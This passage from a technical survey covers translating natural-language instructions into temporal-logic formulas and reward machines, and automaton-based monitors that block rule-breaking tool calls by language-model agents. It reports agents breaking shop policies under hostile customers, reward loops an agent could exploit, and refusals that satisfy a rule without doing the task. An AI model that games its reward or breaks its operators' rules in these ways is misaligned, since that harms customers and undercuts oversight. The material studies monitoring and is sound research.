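In all these tests, a new specification recombines propositions the agent already knows. An agent that has learned *coffee*, *mail*, *office* and *decoration* may be able to fetch the mail before the coffee, or to avoid the office until it has both. It can't water a plant if no proposition describes watering and it has never learned how. Policies that take ordinary sentences as input accept a wider vocabulary, but sentences can be ambiguous.

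Even a formula that looks very different from the training tasks may contain familiar steps. Guo and colleagues point out that DeepLTL had probably seen the sequences behind the original ZoneEnv formulas during training. But one badly learned proposition can cause failures on many specifications. Jackermeier and Abate found that performance in FlatWorld generally fell as they increased the number of propositions from 8 to 20. They explain that a policy that hasn't learned to reach a region fails every task that requires it.

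Vaezipoor and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which they changed how the network represents each symbol, and the agent then handled unseen propositions. Describing symbols by features such as colour and shape can relate a new object to familiar ones, which an arbitrary code for each symbol can't do. The agent would still need a labelling function that recognises the new object. LTL2Action assumes that this function makes no errors, and a wrong label would remove part of the formula before the agent had satisfied it.

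## Translating natural language into formulas and machines

People usually describe a task in a sentence, not a formula. A language model can translate the sentence into a formula or a reward machine, but the translation must specify details that the sentence leaves open.

### One sentence, four formulas

Consider the instruction "Bring the coffee and then the mail, without touching the decorations." Let *coffee* be true when the agent delivers the coffee, *mail* when it delivers the mail, and *decoration* when it touches a decoration.

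The words "and then" have a loose and a strict reading. The loose reading, F (coffee ∧ F mail), requires a mail delivery after the coffee but allows earlier ones. The strict reading, ¬mail U (coffee ∧ F mail), also forbids any mail before the coffee. An agent that delivers mail, then coffee, then more mail satisfies only the loose reading.

The word "without" can apply to the whole run, as in G ¬decoration, or only to the errand, as in ¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U mail)). An agent that delivers both items and then knocks over a decoration violates the first formula but satisfies the second.

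Combining the readings gives four formulas, and two traces are enough to tell them apart:

| Order | Decorations | Formula | {mail}, {coffee}, {mail} | {coffee}, {mail}, {decoration} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loose | never | F (coffee ∧ F mail) ∧ G ¬decoration | yes | no |
| strict | never | (¬mail U (coffee ∧ F mail)) ∧ G ¬decoration | no | no |
| loose | not during the errand | ¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U mail)) | yes | yes |
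| strict | not during the errand | (¬decoration ∧ ¬mail) U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U mail)) | no | yes |

Each row has a different pair of answers, so a user can say whether each of these two runs would be acceptable, and that picks out a formula without the user having to read one. The translator has to choose a formula even if the user has never thought about either run.

Translation systems often use the loose order. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) notes that many systems translate "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping" as F (prop₁ ∧ F prop₂). This does little harm with the bookbag, because a robot can't deliver a bag it hasn't found, but nothing prevents an agent from delivering the mail before the coffee.

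Ambiguity also makes translators harder to score, since a test with one reference formula counts formulas for the sentence's other readings as errors. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which uses a logic for what groups of agents can achieve, instead requires the translator to produce every reading on the reference list.

### Placeholders and names

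Many translators work in three steps. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, call them lifting, translation and grounding. For the example sentence, they could go like this:

1. Lifting finds the phrases that describe events and replaces them with placeholders: "Prop₁ and then prop₂, without prop₃."
2. Translation turns the shortened sentence into a formula: F (prop₁ ∧ F prop₂) ∧ G ¬prop₃.
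3. Grounding replaces each placeholder with a proposition that the agent's system already has, such as deliver(coffee, office) for prop₁.

Lifting makes the second step much easier. "Water the plant and then feed the cat, without waking the baby" has the same lifted form as the coffee sentence, so a small model can learn a few dozen sentence patterns and apply them to any subject. Grounding here only means finding the right name for an event, and the labelling function still has to detect whether the event has happened.

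Three systems from 2023 divide the work differently. In nl2spec, a language model translates fragments of the sentence separately and shows the user which part of the formula came from each, so the user can correct one fragment without rewriting the rest. NL2TL uses GPT-3.5 for lifting and a smaller trained model for translation. Lang2LTL also grounds each phrase by turning it into a numerical embedding and looking for the most similar entry in a database of known places and objects.

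English and colleagues built a benchmark with three settings, in which each sentence has both a lifted formula and a grounded one. The *GinSign* study used it to compare several systems, including its own:

| System | Correct lifted formula | Grounded: traffic lights | Grounded: search and rescue | Grounded: warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2TL, with grounding added | 95–99% | 60% | 54% | 46% |
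| Lang2LTL | 100% | 74% | 59% | 39% |
| GinSign | 100% | 98% | 93% | 95% |

The older systems nearly always got the structure right but often chose the wrong names. The warehouse was hardest because its sentences describe objects indirectly, calling a bench a "long chair" and a wine glass a "glass for alcoholic beverage". GinSign first chooses the action, such as *deliver*, and then considers only objects and places that fit it.

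GinSign would probably lead by less in a new building. Its developers also created the benchmark, which has only 43 sentence patterns, and they trained GinSign on the benchmark's three settings. When they withheld some of the warehouse's object names from training, GinSign's F1 score for choosing objects, which accounts for both missed and false matches, fell from 94 to 67 per cent.

### Same text, same meaning

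The easiest way to score a translation is to compare its text with a reference formula, but this can penalize a correct translation or give a high score to an incorrect one. For example, ¬F decoration and G ¬decoration look different, but the same traces satisfy both. F (coffee ∧ F mail) and F coffee ∧ F mail differ only in their brackets, but the second allows the two deliveries in either order.

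*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) counts a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the reference. The Spot tool can check this by looking for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. The formulas are equivalent if no such trace exists, and any trace it finds is an example of what the translator got wrong.

Valid syntax is a much weaker standard than equivalence, as results from two studies show:

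| Study | Translator | Valid formula | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | GPT-4o with five examples | 78% | 15% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples | 80% | 15% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | NeuroNL2LTL | 94% | 28% |
| *LTLGuard* | LTLGuard with Mistral-7B | 93% | 39% |
| *LTLGuard* | LTLGuard with Mistral-Nemo-12B | 93% | 67% |

*LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with a program that allows only grammatical formulas and a search for similar solved examples. For Mistral-7B, this raised the share of valid formulas from 10 to 93 per cent, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7 to 39 per cent. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) also enforces the grammar. Its test required both the right propositions and the right structure. The general-purpose models in its comparison are from 2024.

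More recent models do better, at least on an easier test. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models from 2025 on fifteen requirements from real software documents. Each model translated every requirement five times, and the researchers judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first try 83 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 81 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 75 per cent and GPT 5-mini, the weakest, 63 per cent. With 75 formulas per model, the gap between the top two is one formula. The models could also invent their own propositions, so the test did not require the kind of grounding that caused most of the errors in the warehouse.

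Length and apparent complexity predicted difficulty poorly. Every model succeeded on every attempt at a requirement that the researchers had rated hard, about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happened. But only 17 per cent of attempts succeeded on a rule that allows a manual override except under two conditions. GPT 5-mini's formula required the system to permit an override when neither condition held but did not forbid one when either did, so a system that always permits an override would satisfy it.

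This mistake is easy to miss because the formula contains all the right terms. For example, translating "You may enter except during meetings" as "whenever there is no meeting, entry is allowed" fails to forbid entry during meetings. Newcomb and Ochoa recorded 23 errors in which a formula could accept runs that violate the requirement, and 32 in which it left out part of the requirement. An agent trained on a formula with such a gap has no reason to obey the missing rule.

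### ARM-FM: writing the whole machine

In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward machine directly, without first producing a formula. The model receives a description of the task and a picture of the environment. One copy of the model, the generator, writes a machine. A second copy, the critic, checks it for missing events, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit, and the generator revises it. After several rounds, a similar loop produces the labelling function as Python code. The model also writes a short instruction for each machine state, such as "Pick up a blue key".

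In MiniGrid's DoorKey task, an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. GPT-4o wrote this machine for it:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | the agent has the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | the agent no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₁ | the door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₂ | the agent is at the goal | u₃ | 1 |

The labelling code reads the simulator's internal data. For example, it checks whether the agent has the key by looking up the type of object the agent is carrying, a record that a physical robot does not have.

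The agent's policy receives an embedding of the current state's instruction. Similar sentences have similar embeddings, so what the agent learns from "Pick up a red key" can help with "Pick up a blue key", even if the two instructions belong to different machines. The automaton embeddings of Yalcinkaya and colleagues instead represent a task's structure. During training, the agent receives rewards from both the machine and the environment.

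Creus Castanver and colleagues tested ARM-FM in four environments:

- In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, they used DoorKey at several sizes and three longer tasks with locked doors, keys and obstacles. ARM-FM solved all three longer tasks. Ordinary deep Q-learning, a version with a bonus for exploring and a language model that chose the actions itself all made no progress on them.
- In Craftium, a 3D world similar to Minecraft, the agent had to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. It consistently completed the sequence with the generated machine, whereas the same learning algorithm made hardly any progress when only the diamond earned a reward.
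- In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm had to move and assemble objects. ARM-FM had higher success rates than learning from a reward for success alone in most of the tasks.
- In XLand-MiniGrid, one agent learned up to ten tasks at once. Only the full method, with both the machine's rewards and the embeddings, maintained high performance with ten tasks. In a separate demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third that recombined their steps.

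These averages cover only three training runs, which is enough to distinguish solving a task from making no progress, but not to measure the smaller gaps in Meta-World precisely. The baselines also lacked the intermediate rewards and the code that detects each stage. The experiments therefore show that a generated machine is much better than a reward given only at the end, but not how it compares with a machine written by an expert.

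Human help was optional, but a person intervened in two of the MiniGrid tasks and all the Meta-World tasks. One MiniGrid machine had no transition for dropping the key, and another gave too few intermediate rewards. In Meta-World, the first reward values led the arm to grasp objects without moving them to their destination, so a person rescaled the rewards. A critic that reads only the machine can easily miss this problem because it shows up in the agent's behaviour.

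The largest test covered 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, for which open models of various sizes wrote the machines, code and instructions without human help. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged the larger models' results correct more often. The trend is plausible, but the judge belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B, one of the models it rated highly, and may make the same mistakes. For example, if both misread "except", the judge would approve the faulty machines that resulted.

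None of the machines that Creus Castanver and colleagues print has a failure state, and the machines' negative rewards penalise only lost progress, such as dropping a key. The training results are therefore evidence that language models can write achievement conditions, but not that they can write safety conditions.

### ARM-FM's guarantee

Creus Castanver and colleagues state that a policy optimal for the generated machine is also optimal for the original task under two assumptions. The rewards around any loop in the machine must add up to 0 or less, and the final reward must exceed everything an agent can collect without finishing.

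The Meta-World machine they print violates the first assumption, although they write that all their machines satisfy it. Approaching an object gives a reward of 0.2, grasping it gives 0.4, and dropping it gives −0.4 and returns the machine to its initial state. An agent that repeats this loop gains 0.2 each time, so after eight rounds it has collected 1.6, more than the 1.5 reward for success.

An agent that discounts later rewards can also gain from a loop whose rewards add up to exactly 0. In DoorKey, taking the key gives a reward of 0.2 and dropping it gives −0.2. With γ = 0.99, the value in these experiments, dropping the key 50 steps after taking it reduces the penalty to 0.2 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.12, which leaves a gain of 0.08. Potential-based shaping avoids this by including γ in the bonus.

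If outcomes are random, the two assumptions are not enough even without loops or discounting. Suppose a machine gives 0.5 for a milestone and 1 for the goal, and the agent can choose between two routes:

| Route | Chance of the milestone | Chance of the goal after it | Overall success | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.0 |
| B | 55% | 100% | 55% | 0.55 × 1.5 = 0.825 |

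Route B succeeds more often, but the machine favours route A because failed runs on A still earn the milestone reward. This matters less in environments like MiniGrid, where actions usually have predictable results.

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a safer construction. Their language model writes a function that measures progress on the task, and the agent receives potential-based bonuses calculated from that function. If the potential is 0 whenever a run ends, a poor progress function can at worst slow learning. The environment still supplies the reward for success, so the method assumes that someone has already defined success.

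### Adding rewards or demonstrations

ARM-FM relies on the task description alone. Two related methods combine a language model with other evidence, according to Creus Castanver and colleagues' comparison:

| Method | What the language model provides | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ARM-FM | the machine, the labelling code and the instructions | none required |
| LARL-RM (Alsadat and colleagues, 2025) | text that guides a SAT-based search for the machine | the agent's experience |
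| L*LM (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) | answers to the L* algorithm's questions about traces | expert demonstrations |

LARL-RM uses a language model's advice in searching for a reward machine that fits the observed rewards. Good advice can shorten the search, and the observed rewards can correct bad advice. For example, if the advice is to skip the coffee, the agent may go to the office without it and receive no reward, which shows that the advice was wrong.

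L* needs someone to answer its queries, and such a person can be hard to find. L*LM instead uses a language model to judge whether a given trace would count as success, and uses demonstrations as evidence about what the task description leaves open. If an expert always delivers the coffee before any mail, the task is more likely to require that order. But if every demonstration ends when the mail arrives, the demonstrations can't show whether touching a decoration afterwards would matter. L*LM produces an automaton and doesn't train an agent.

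Language and data can each supply information that the other lacks. The phrase "without touching the decorations" directly states a prohibition that examples of careful deliveries may never reveal. Data can show which of several possible meanings the speaker intended.

### Checking the translation

Most readers can misunderstand a specification that is readable in principle. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check specifications in signal temporal logic for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants judged whether every plan that satisfied a specification would win (making it "valid"), some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

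The participants usually approved the specifications they read, whether those were valid or allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better. Rewriting the formulas as indented English text or as decision trees made no significant difference.

Participants had to reason about the game as well as read the formula, so the score is weak evidence of how well people understand a short formula on its own. The task does resemble a designer's, which is to determine whether the specification accepts any unacceptable behaviour. The bias is a particular concern for machine translation, where a common error is a formula that accepts too much.

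In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how students and researchers understand LTL. Participants made the most errors when translating English into formulas but, according to Siu and colleagues, tended to do well when translating formulas into English. This difference is an argument for back-translation, in which a program or a model turns the formula into English and the user compares the result with the original instruction.

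Back-translation can hide the ambiguity it should reveal. If a model turns F (coffee ∧ F mail) back into "Deliver the coffee and then the mail", the user sees a match whether or not they meant to allow an earlier mail delivery as well. A literal version, such as "At some point the agent delivers coffee, and after that it delivers mail; it may also deliver mail earlier", is clumsier but more useful. Newcomb and Ochoa found the models' own explanations helpful for difficult formulas. However, if a model reverses a condition by mistake, its explanation may still describe the unreversed condition. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend also using a program that draws the formula as a timeline, since the drawing depends only on the formula.

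Users can judge an example trace more easily than a formula. English and colleagues provide one acceptable and one unacceptable trace for every sentence in their benchmark. On search-and-rescue sentences, NL2TL's grounded formulas correctly classified 75 per cent of the acceptable traces and 79 per cent of the unacceptable ones, but only 54 per cent of the formulas classified both traces correctly. Testing only acceptable traces would therefore overstate accuracy, and a formula that accepts every trace would score 100 per cent.

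The choice of traces also matters. All four formulas for the coffee and mail accept {coffee}, {mail} and reject {decoration}, {coffee}, {mail}, so these two traces cannot show which one the translator chose. Traces that separate the formulas are less obvious, but an equivalence checker can find them. A tool could ask a language model for several translations, use the checker to find a trace on which two of them differ, and ask the user whether that run would be acceptable. Newcomb and Ochoa's results suggest this would often help, because at least one of five attempts was right for 87 to 93 per cent of the requirements, depending on the model.

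Running a reward machine on even one trace can also expose errors that are hard to spot by reading. The machine that Creus Castanver and colleagues print for Craftium should reward the agent for collecting wood, stone, iron and a diamond in turn. On the trace {wood}, {stone}, {iron}, {diamond}, it gives 0.25, 0, 0 and 0, because it assigns the last three rewards to transitions from the initial state that the machine can't make. This may be only a printing error, since the trained agent learned the whole sequence.

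Automatic checks can detect some errors without a user's help. A program can test whether any trace satisfies a formula and whether any trace violates it, which rules out impossible and trivial specifications. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86 per cent of the outputs had valid syntax and passed both tests, but only 28 per cent had the right meaning. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review not yet peer-reviewed, similarly distinguishes evidence that a reward runs from evidence that it represents the intended task. It treats the trained agent's behaviour as a further test, since an agent may exploit a reward that looks right on ordinary runs.

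A designer can use a model checker to answer more specific questions, such as whether any run that satisfies the formula includes a broken decoration. For the two formulas that protect decorations only during the errand, {coffee}, {mail}, {decoration} is such a run. With a model of the building, the designer can also check whether the agent can complete the errand at all, or whether a decoration blocks the only door. But somebody has to think of each question, so a rule missing from both the instruction and the questions will also be missing from the specification.

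## Automata specifications for language-model agents

A language-model agent receives its task as a written instruction and acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like look up an order, send an email or issue a refund. At each turn, the model writes a message or a tool call. A surrounding program runs the call and adds the output to the transcript, which the model reads before its next turn. The model works out from the transcript which stage the task has reached and what counts as finished, and nothing outside the model has to record either.

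A grid-world agent that observes only its position needs the machine state as memory, but a language-model agent's transcript already contains the whole history. The model may still misread that history or fail to follow a rule at the top of it. An automaton is useful instead because it can keep an exact record of the task stage outside the model.

### A machine for refunds

Suppose a shop gives its customer-service agent two rules. The agent must not issue a refund before it has verified the customer's identity, and every ticket must end in a refund or a refusal with a reason. Four propositions are enough:

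- *verified*: a lookup has returned the account that owns the order
- *refund*: the agent calls the refund tool
- *refusal*: the agent calls the refusal tool and fills in the reason
- *stop*: the agent ends the conversation

At most one of them is true at each step, and a refund or refusal closes the ticket. Any event that the table doesn't list leaves the machine state unchanged.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
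|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (not verified) | *verified* | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | *refusal* | done | 1 |
| u₀ | *refund* | failed | 0 |
| u₁ (verified) | *refund* or *refusal* | done | 1 |
| u₀ or u₁ | *stop* | failed | 0 |

Here are a good run and a bad one:

| Tool calls | Trace | Machine states | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up customer, read order, refund | {verified}, {}, {refund} | u₀ → u₁ → u₁ → done | 1 |
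| read order, refund | {}, {refund} | u₀ → u₀ → failed | 0 |

A developer can use this machine in three ways. During training, it can supply the reward, giving 1 for the good run and 0 for the bad run, so the model learns to verify customers first. It can also track progress by adding a line such as "identity not verified" to the model's input, though the model can still call the refund tool. Finally, it can monitor tool calls, checking each one before the tool runs and blocking the refund if the customer hasn't been verified. After blocking the refund, the machine stays in u₀, and the agent can still verify the customer.

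A monitor works like the shields described earlier, except that it often checks only whether the next call breaks a rule, not whether the agent can still finish the task afterwards. It also can't perform a missing action for the agent. If the agent tries to stop without issuing a refund or refusal, the monitor can only reject the attempt and explain what is missing. *MENTOR* (2026) includes such required actions in its temporal-logic rules and advises the agent on which call would make progress.

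### Telling the model which stage is active

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compared a tracker with a monitor on the same tasks. In each simulated conversation, a user gives the agent a purchasing project and asks for its steps out of order, for example ten steps over 44 turns. The user also cancels a step and mentions finished steps again. The agent succeeds only if it carries out every required step, exactly once unless the user orders a repeat, and no other steps.

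The researchers tested four set-ups. The agent had only the transcript, or also an accurate checklist, or also an instruction for the current turn, such as "already done". In the fourth set-up, a monitor gave the same instructions and rejected any action that the task's state ruled out. These are the success rates over 128 conversations each, for two open models:

| Set-up | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
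|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction for the turn | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Monitor | 98% | 98% | 95% |

When the model worked without reasoning, showing it the correct state helped much less than telling it what the state implied. In one conversation, the model noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. Qwen3-235B succeeded 70 per cent of the time with a list it kept itself, which was not checked for accuracy, and 55 per cent of the time with the accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state influences the model more than reading it does.

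The monitor's advantage over instructions is less certain. The main scoring method counts a step as repeated even if the model cites the step's completion code while refusing to repeat it. Under a scoring method that corrects for this, the difference between the monitor and instructions was no longer significant for Qwen3-235B.

*HEXIS* (2026) describes a stricter kind of tracker. It compiles an agent's written skills into a state machine and gives the model only the current state's instructions and inputs. In the refund example, a model in u₀ might see only the instructions for verifying a customer.

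### Blocking a call before it runs

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) presented an early monitor for language-model agents in *Plug in the Safety Chip*. They translated English safety rules into LTL, had experts check the formulas and built an automaton from them. When GPT-4 proposed an action that broke a rule, the system blocked it and added an explanation to the prompt. On simulated household tasks with one to five rules, the agent obeyed every rule in all runs and completed 98 per cent of the tasks. When the expert-checked rules were in the prompt rather than enforced by the monitor, the agent completed 96 to 100 per cent of the tasks but obeyed every rule in only 54 to 62 per cent of runs. With the monitor but without expert checking, its safety rate was 84 to 94 per cent, so translation errors accounted for the remaining violations.

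*LogicGuard* (2025) also checks actions against an automaton, in household tasks and in Minecraft. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses simpler rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, one rule requires the user's confirmation before any bank transfer if the recipient is not a family member. These rules have no automaton state, so a rule that depends on earlier steps needs a condition that searches the run so far.

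Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a household robot agent with ten categories of dangerous task, such as pouring water on a laptop. The agent completed up to 79 per cent of the tasks in a category without AgentSpec's rules and none with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59 to 54 per cent with the rules in place.

Their test with a coding agent also produced false alarms. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 that passed, 58 belonged to two categories in which the programs did not contain the requested flaw. Without those 58, the rules flagged 91 per cent of the programs. However, the researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one flag in six interrupted the agent unnecessarily.

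*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called Agent-C, which enforces rules much like those in the refund example. The agent can read an order only if the order exists and belongs to the customer that an earlier lookup found. A logic solver checks whether adding the proposed call to the log would break a rule. If so, Agent-C has the model generate another call. With open models, it can go back and replace just one argument of the call.

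They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a language model plays the customers of a shop or an airline. The shop has 115 ordinary tasks, and the researchers added 17 in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge compliance with the written policy. The results for the shop were:

| Model | Guardrail | Obeyed the rules, ordinary tasks | Obeyed the rules and completed the task | Obeyed the rules, hostile customers |
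|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 38% | 26% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | none | 92% | 71% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93% | 77% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The 100 per cent figures follow from the design, because Agent-C lets through only calls that satisfy the rules its developers encoded. They don't show that those rules cover the shop's whole policy. The completion rates are more informative, because they suggest that after Agent-C blocks a bad call, the agent usually finds a permitted way to finish the task.

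The gain in completed tasks was smaller for the airline. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 70 to 100 per cent, but its completion rate only from 42 to 44 per cent. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C. Agent-C's checks also increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

Compliance depends on how a monitor responds to violations as well as on the rules it enforces. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tested seven models on procedures with up to 50 required tool calls and measured compliance as the weighted share of rules that a run satisfied. One monitor blocked a bad call with a warning but allowed the call if the model repeated it. This raised compliance for five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and lowered it slightly for the two that had complied best without a monitor. A stricter monitor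 ended the run after three violations of the same rule. For four of the seven models, it did worse than both the first monitor and no monitor, because they had no chance to recover.

### Training on compliance

Elkoussy and Perez also used their compliance score as a reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 tasks with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). This method samples several runs for each task, here 16, and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. Compliance made up half of the reward, while answer correctness and similarity to a reference run made up a quarter each.

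On the full benchmark of 360 tasks, average compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and the share of correct answers from 13 to 57 per cent. The average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, correct answers rose from 8 to 46 per cent. The tools did only integer arithmetic. Because the main comparison was with the untrained model, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the temporal rules and how much from rewarding correct answers.

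This reward isn't a reward machine, because it scores the run only once, at the end. No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model agent on a reward machine in the strict sense, where the reward at each step depends on the machine's state. The closest methods are informal. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may exchange dozens of messages with its environment before it receives any reward, which makes it hard to tell which actions helped. The paper addresses this by rewarding milestones.

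Some of the earlier learning methods would be hard to apply to language-model agents. CRM reuses a step taken without coffee as evidence about the same step with coffee. But an agent's transcript shows whether it has verified the customer, so CRM can't reuse a refund call from an unverified conversation as evidence about one from a verified conversation. Potential-based shaping has no effect if the algorithm compares only the undiscounted totals of whole runs, because the bonuses add the same amount to every run's total.

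Partial credit for compliance affects the comparison, but it can also make breaking a rule worthwhile. In Elkoussy and Perez's reward, breaking a rule that carries a tenth of the total weight lowers the reward by 0.05, while turning a wrong answer into a correct one raises it by 0.225. Leaving aside the similarity term, a model therefore earns more by skipping an identity check with that weight if the check would keep it from reaching the right answer. The refund machine avoids this by giving no reward to any run that breaks the rule.

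### What the log can and cannot show

Tool calls suit labelling functions unusually well because the log shows exactly which tools the agent called, with which arguments and in what order. Some rules also require a database query. For example, the shop policy in τ-bench allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, and the log may not show how the customer paid.

Even an exact log records only what the tools did. A lookup by email address shows that the customer knows the address, not that they own the account. The log also doesn't show whether a refusal is fair. The refund machine gives a reward of 1 for any refusal with a reason, so an agent trained on it with discounting would do best by immediately refusing every ticket. The designer could prevent this by adding a proposition for whether the order qualifies for a refund, which may be possible to check in the database.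 No tool call records whether the customer's problem is solved, which is a matter of judgement.

Elkoussy and Perez encountered a similar problem when they tested whether agents based their answers about software on the files they had read. Their rule required every name, path and number in an answer to appear in some tool output. An answer such as "I don't know" satisfies the rule because it contains no names, paths or numbers. More answers satisfied the rule under a stricter prompt, but for the larger models most of the additional passing answers were refusals.

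Some systems use a language model to label free text, which brings back the detector errors discussed earlier. *MENTOR* labels the task description and some tool outputs this way. In the purchasing test by Zhang and colleagues, a model had to match each request to a step of the project. When the researchers had another model reword the requests, the share of correct matches fell from 100 to about 98 per cent, or roughly one error per 44-turn conversation. These errors reduced the monitor's success rate from 100 to 78 per cent. The set-ups with only a transcript or a checklist didn't get significantly worse, because they don't depend on the matching.

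A monitor can lower an agent's performance when its labels depend on judgement. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from free text when a planned action is due, Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with the transcript alone and 0.72 with a checklist. It scored 0.55 with a monitor that used another model call to judge what was due and enforced the result. The monitor rejected about 22 choices per run, and 17 of them were correct.

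### Are written rules enough?

A capable model may follow a clear written rule without an automaton. In a small version of the purchasing test, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in all 32 conversations using only the transcript when its instructions included a rule to carry out each step once. Without that rule, it succeeded in 16. The missing rule caused these failures, and adding one sentence took less work than building a monitor. A monitor also helps little if the model rarely breaks the rules. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, a monitor for the airline's policy made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which seldom attempted a forbidden change.

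The same monitor raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39 to 54 per cent. But displaying the record without enforcing it gave 52 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't require blocking anything.

The case for enforcement is stronger when violations have serious consequences or someone is trying to cause them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in only 8 of the shop's 115 ordinary tasks, but at that rate it would break them in about 700 of 10,000 conversations. With hostile customers, it broke them in 13 of 17 tasks. In one case it tried to refund a credit-card purchase to the customer's PayPal account, which its instructions prohibited. A low violation rate on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves under pressure. Seventeen tasks are too few for a precise rate, however, and the model dates from 2025, so newer ones may resist such customers better.

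The number of rules may also matter. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a physical robot with more than five rules in the prompt. GPT-4 alone never obeyed all of them, while the monitored version always did. The test covered only two tasks and used a model from 2023, but shops and airlines have far more than five rules.

Blocking a call isn't always safe. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight and the monitor then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight. Elkoussy and Perez point out that the right response may be to undo earlier steps or ask a person for help, which a rule about the next call doesn't cover. Blocking is easier to justify for the refund rule, because the agent can verify the customer and try again.
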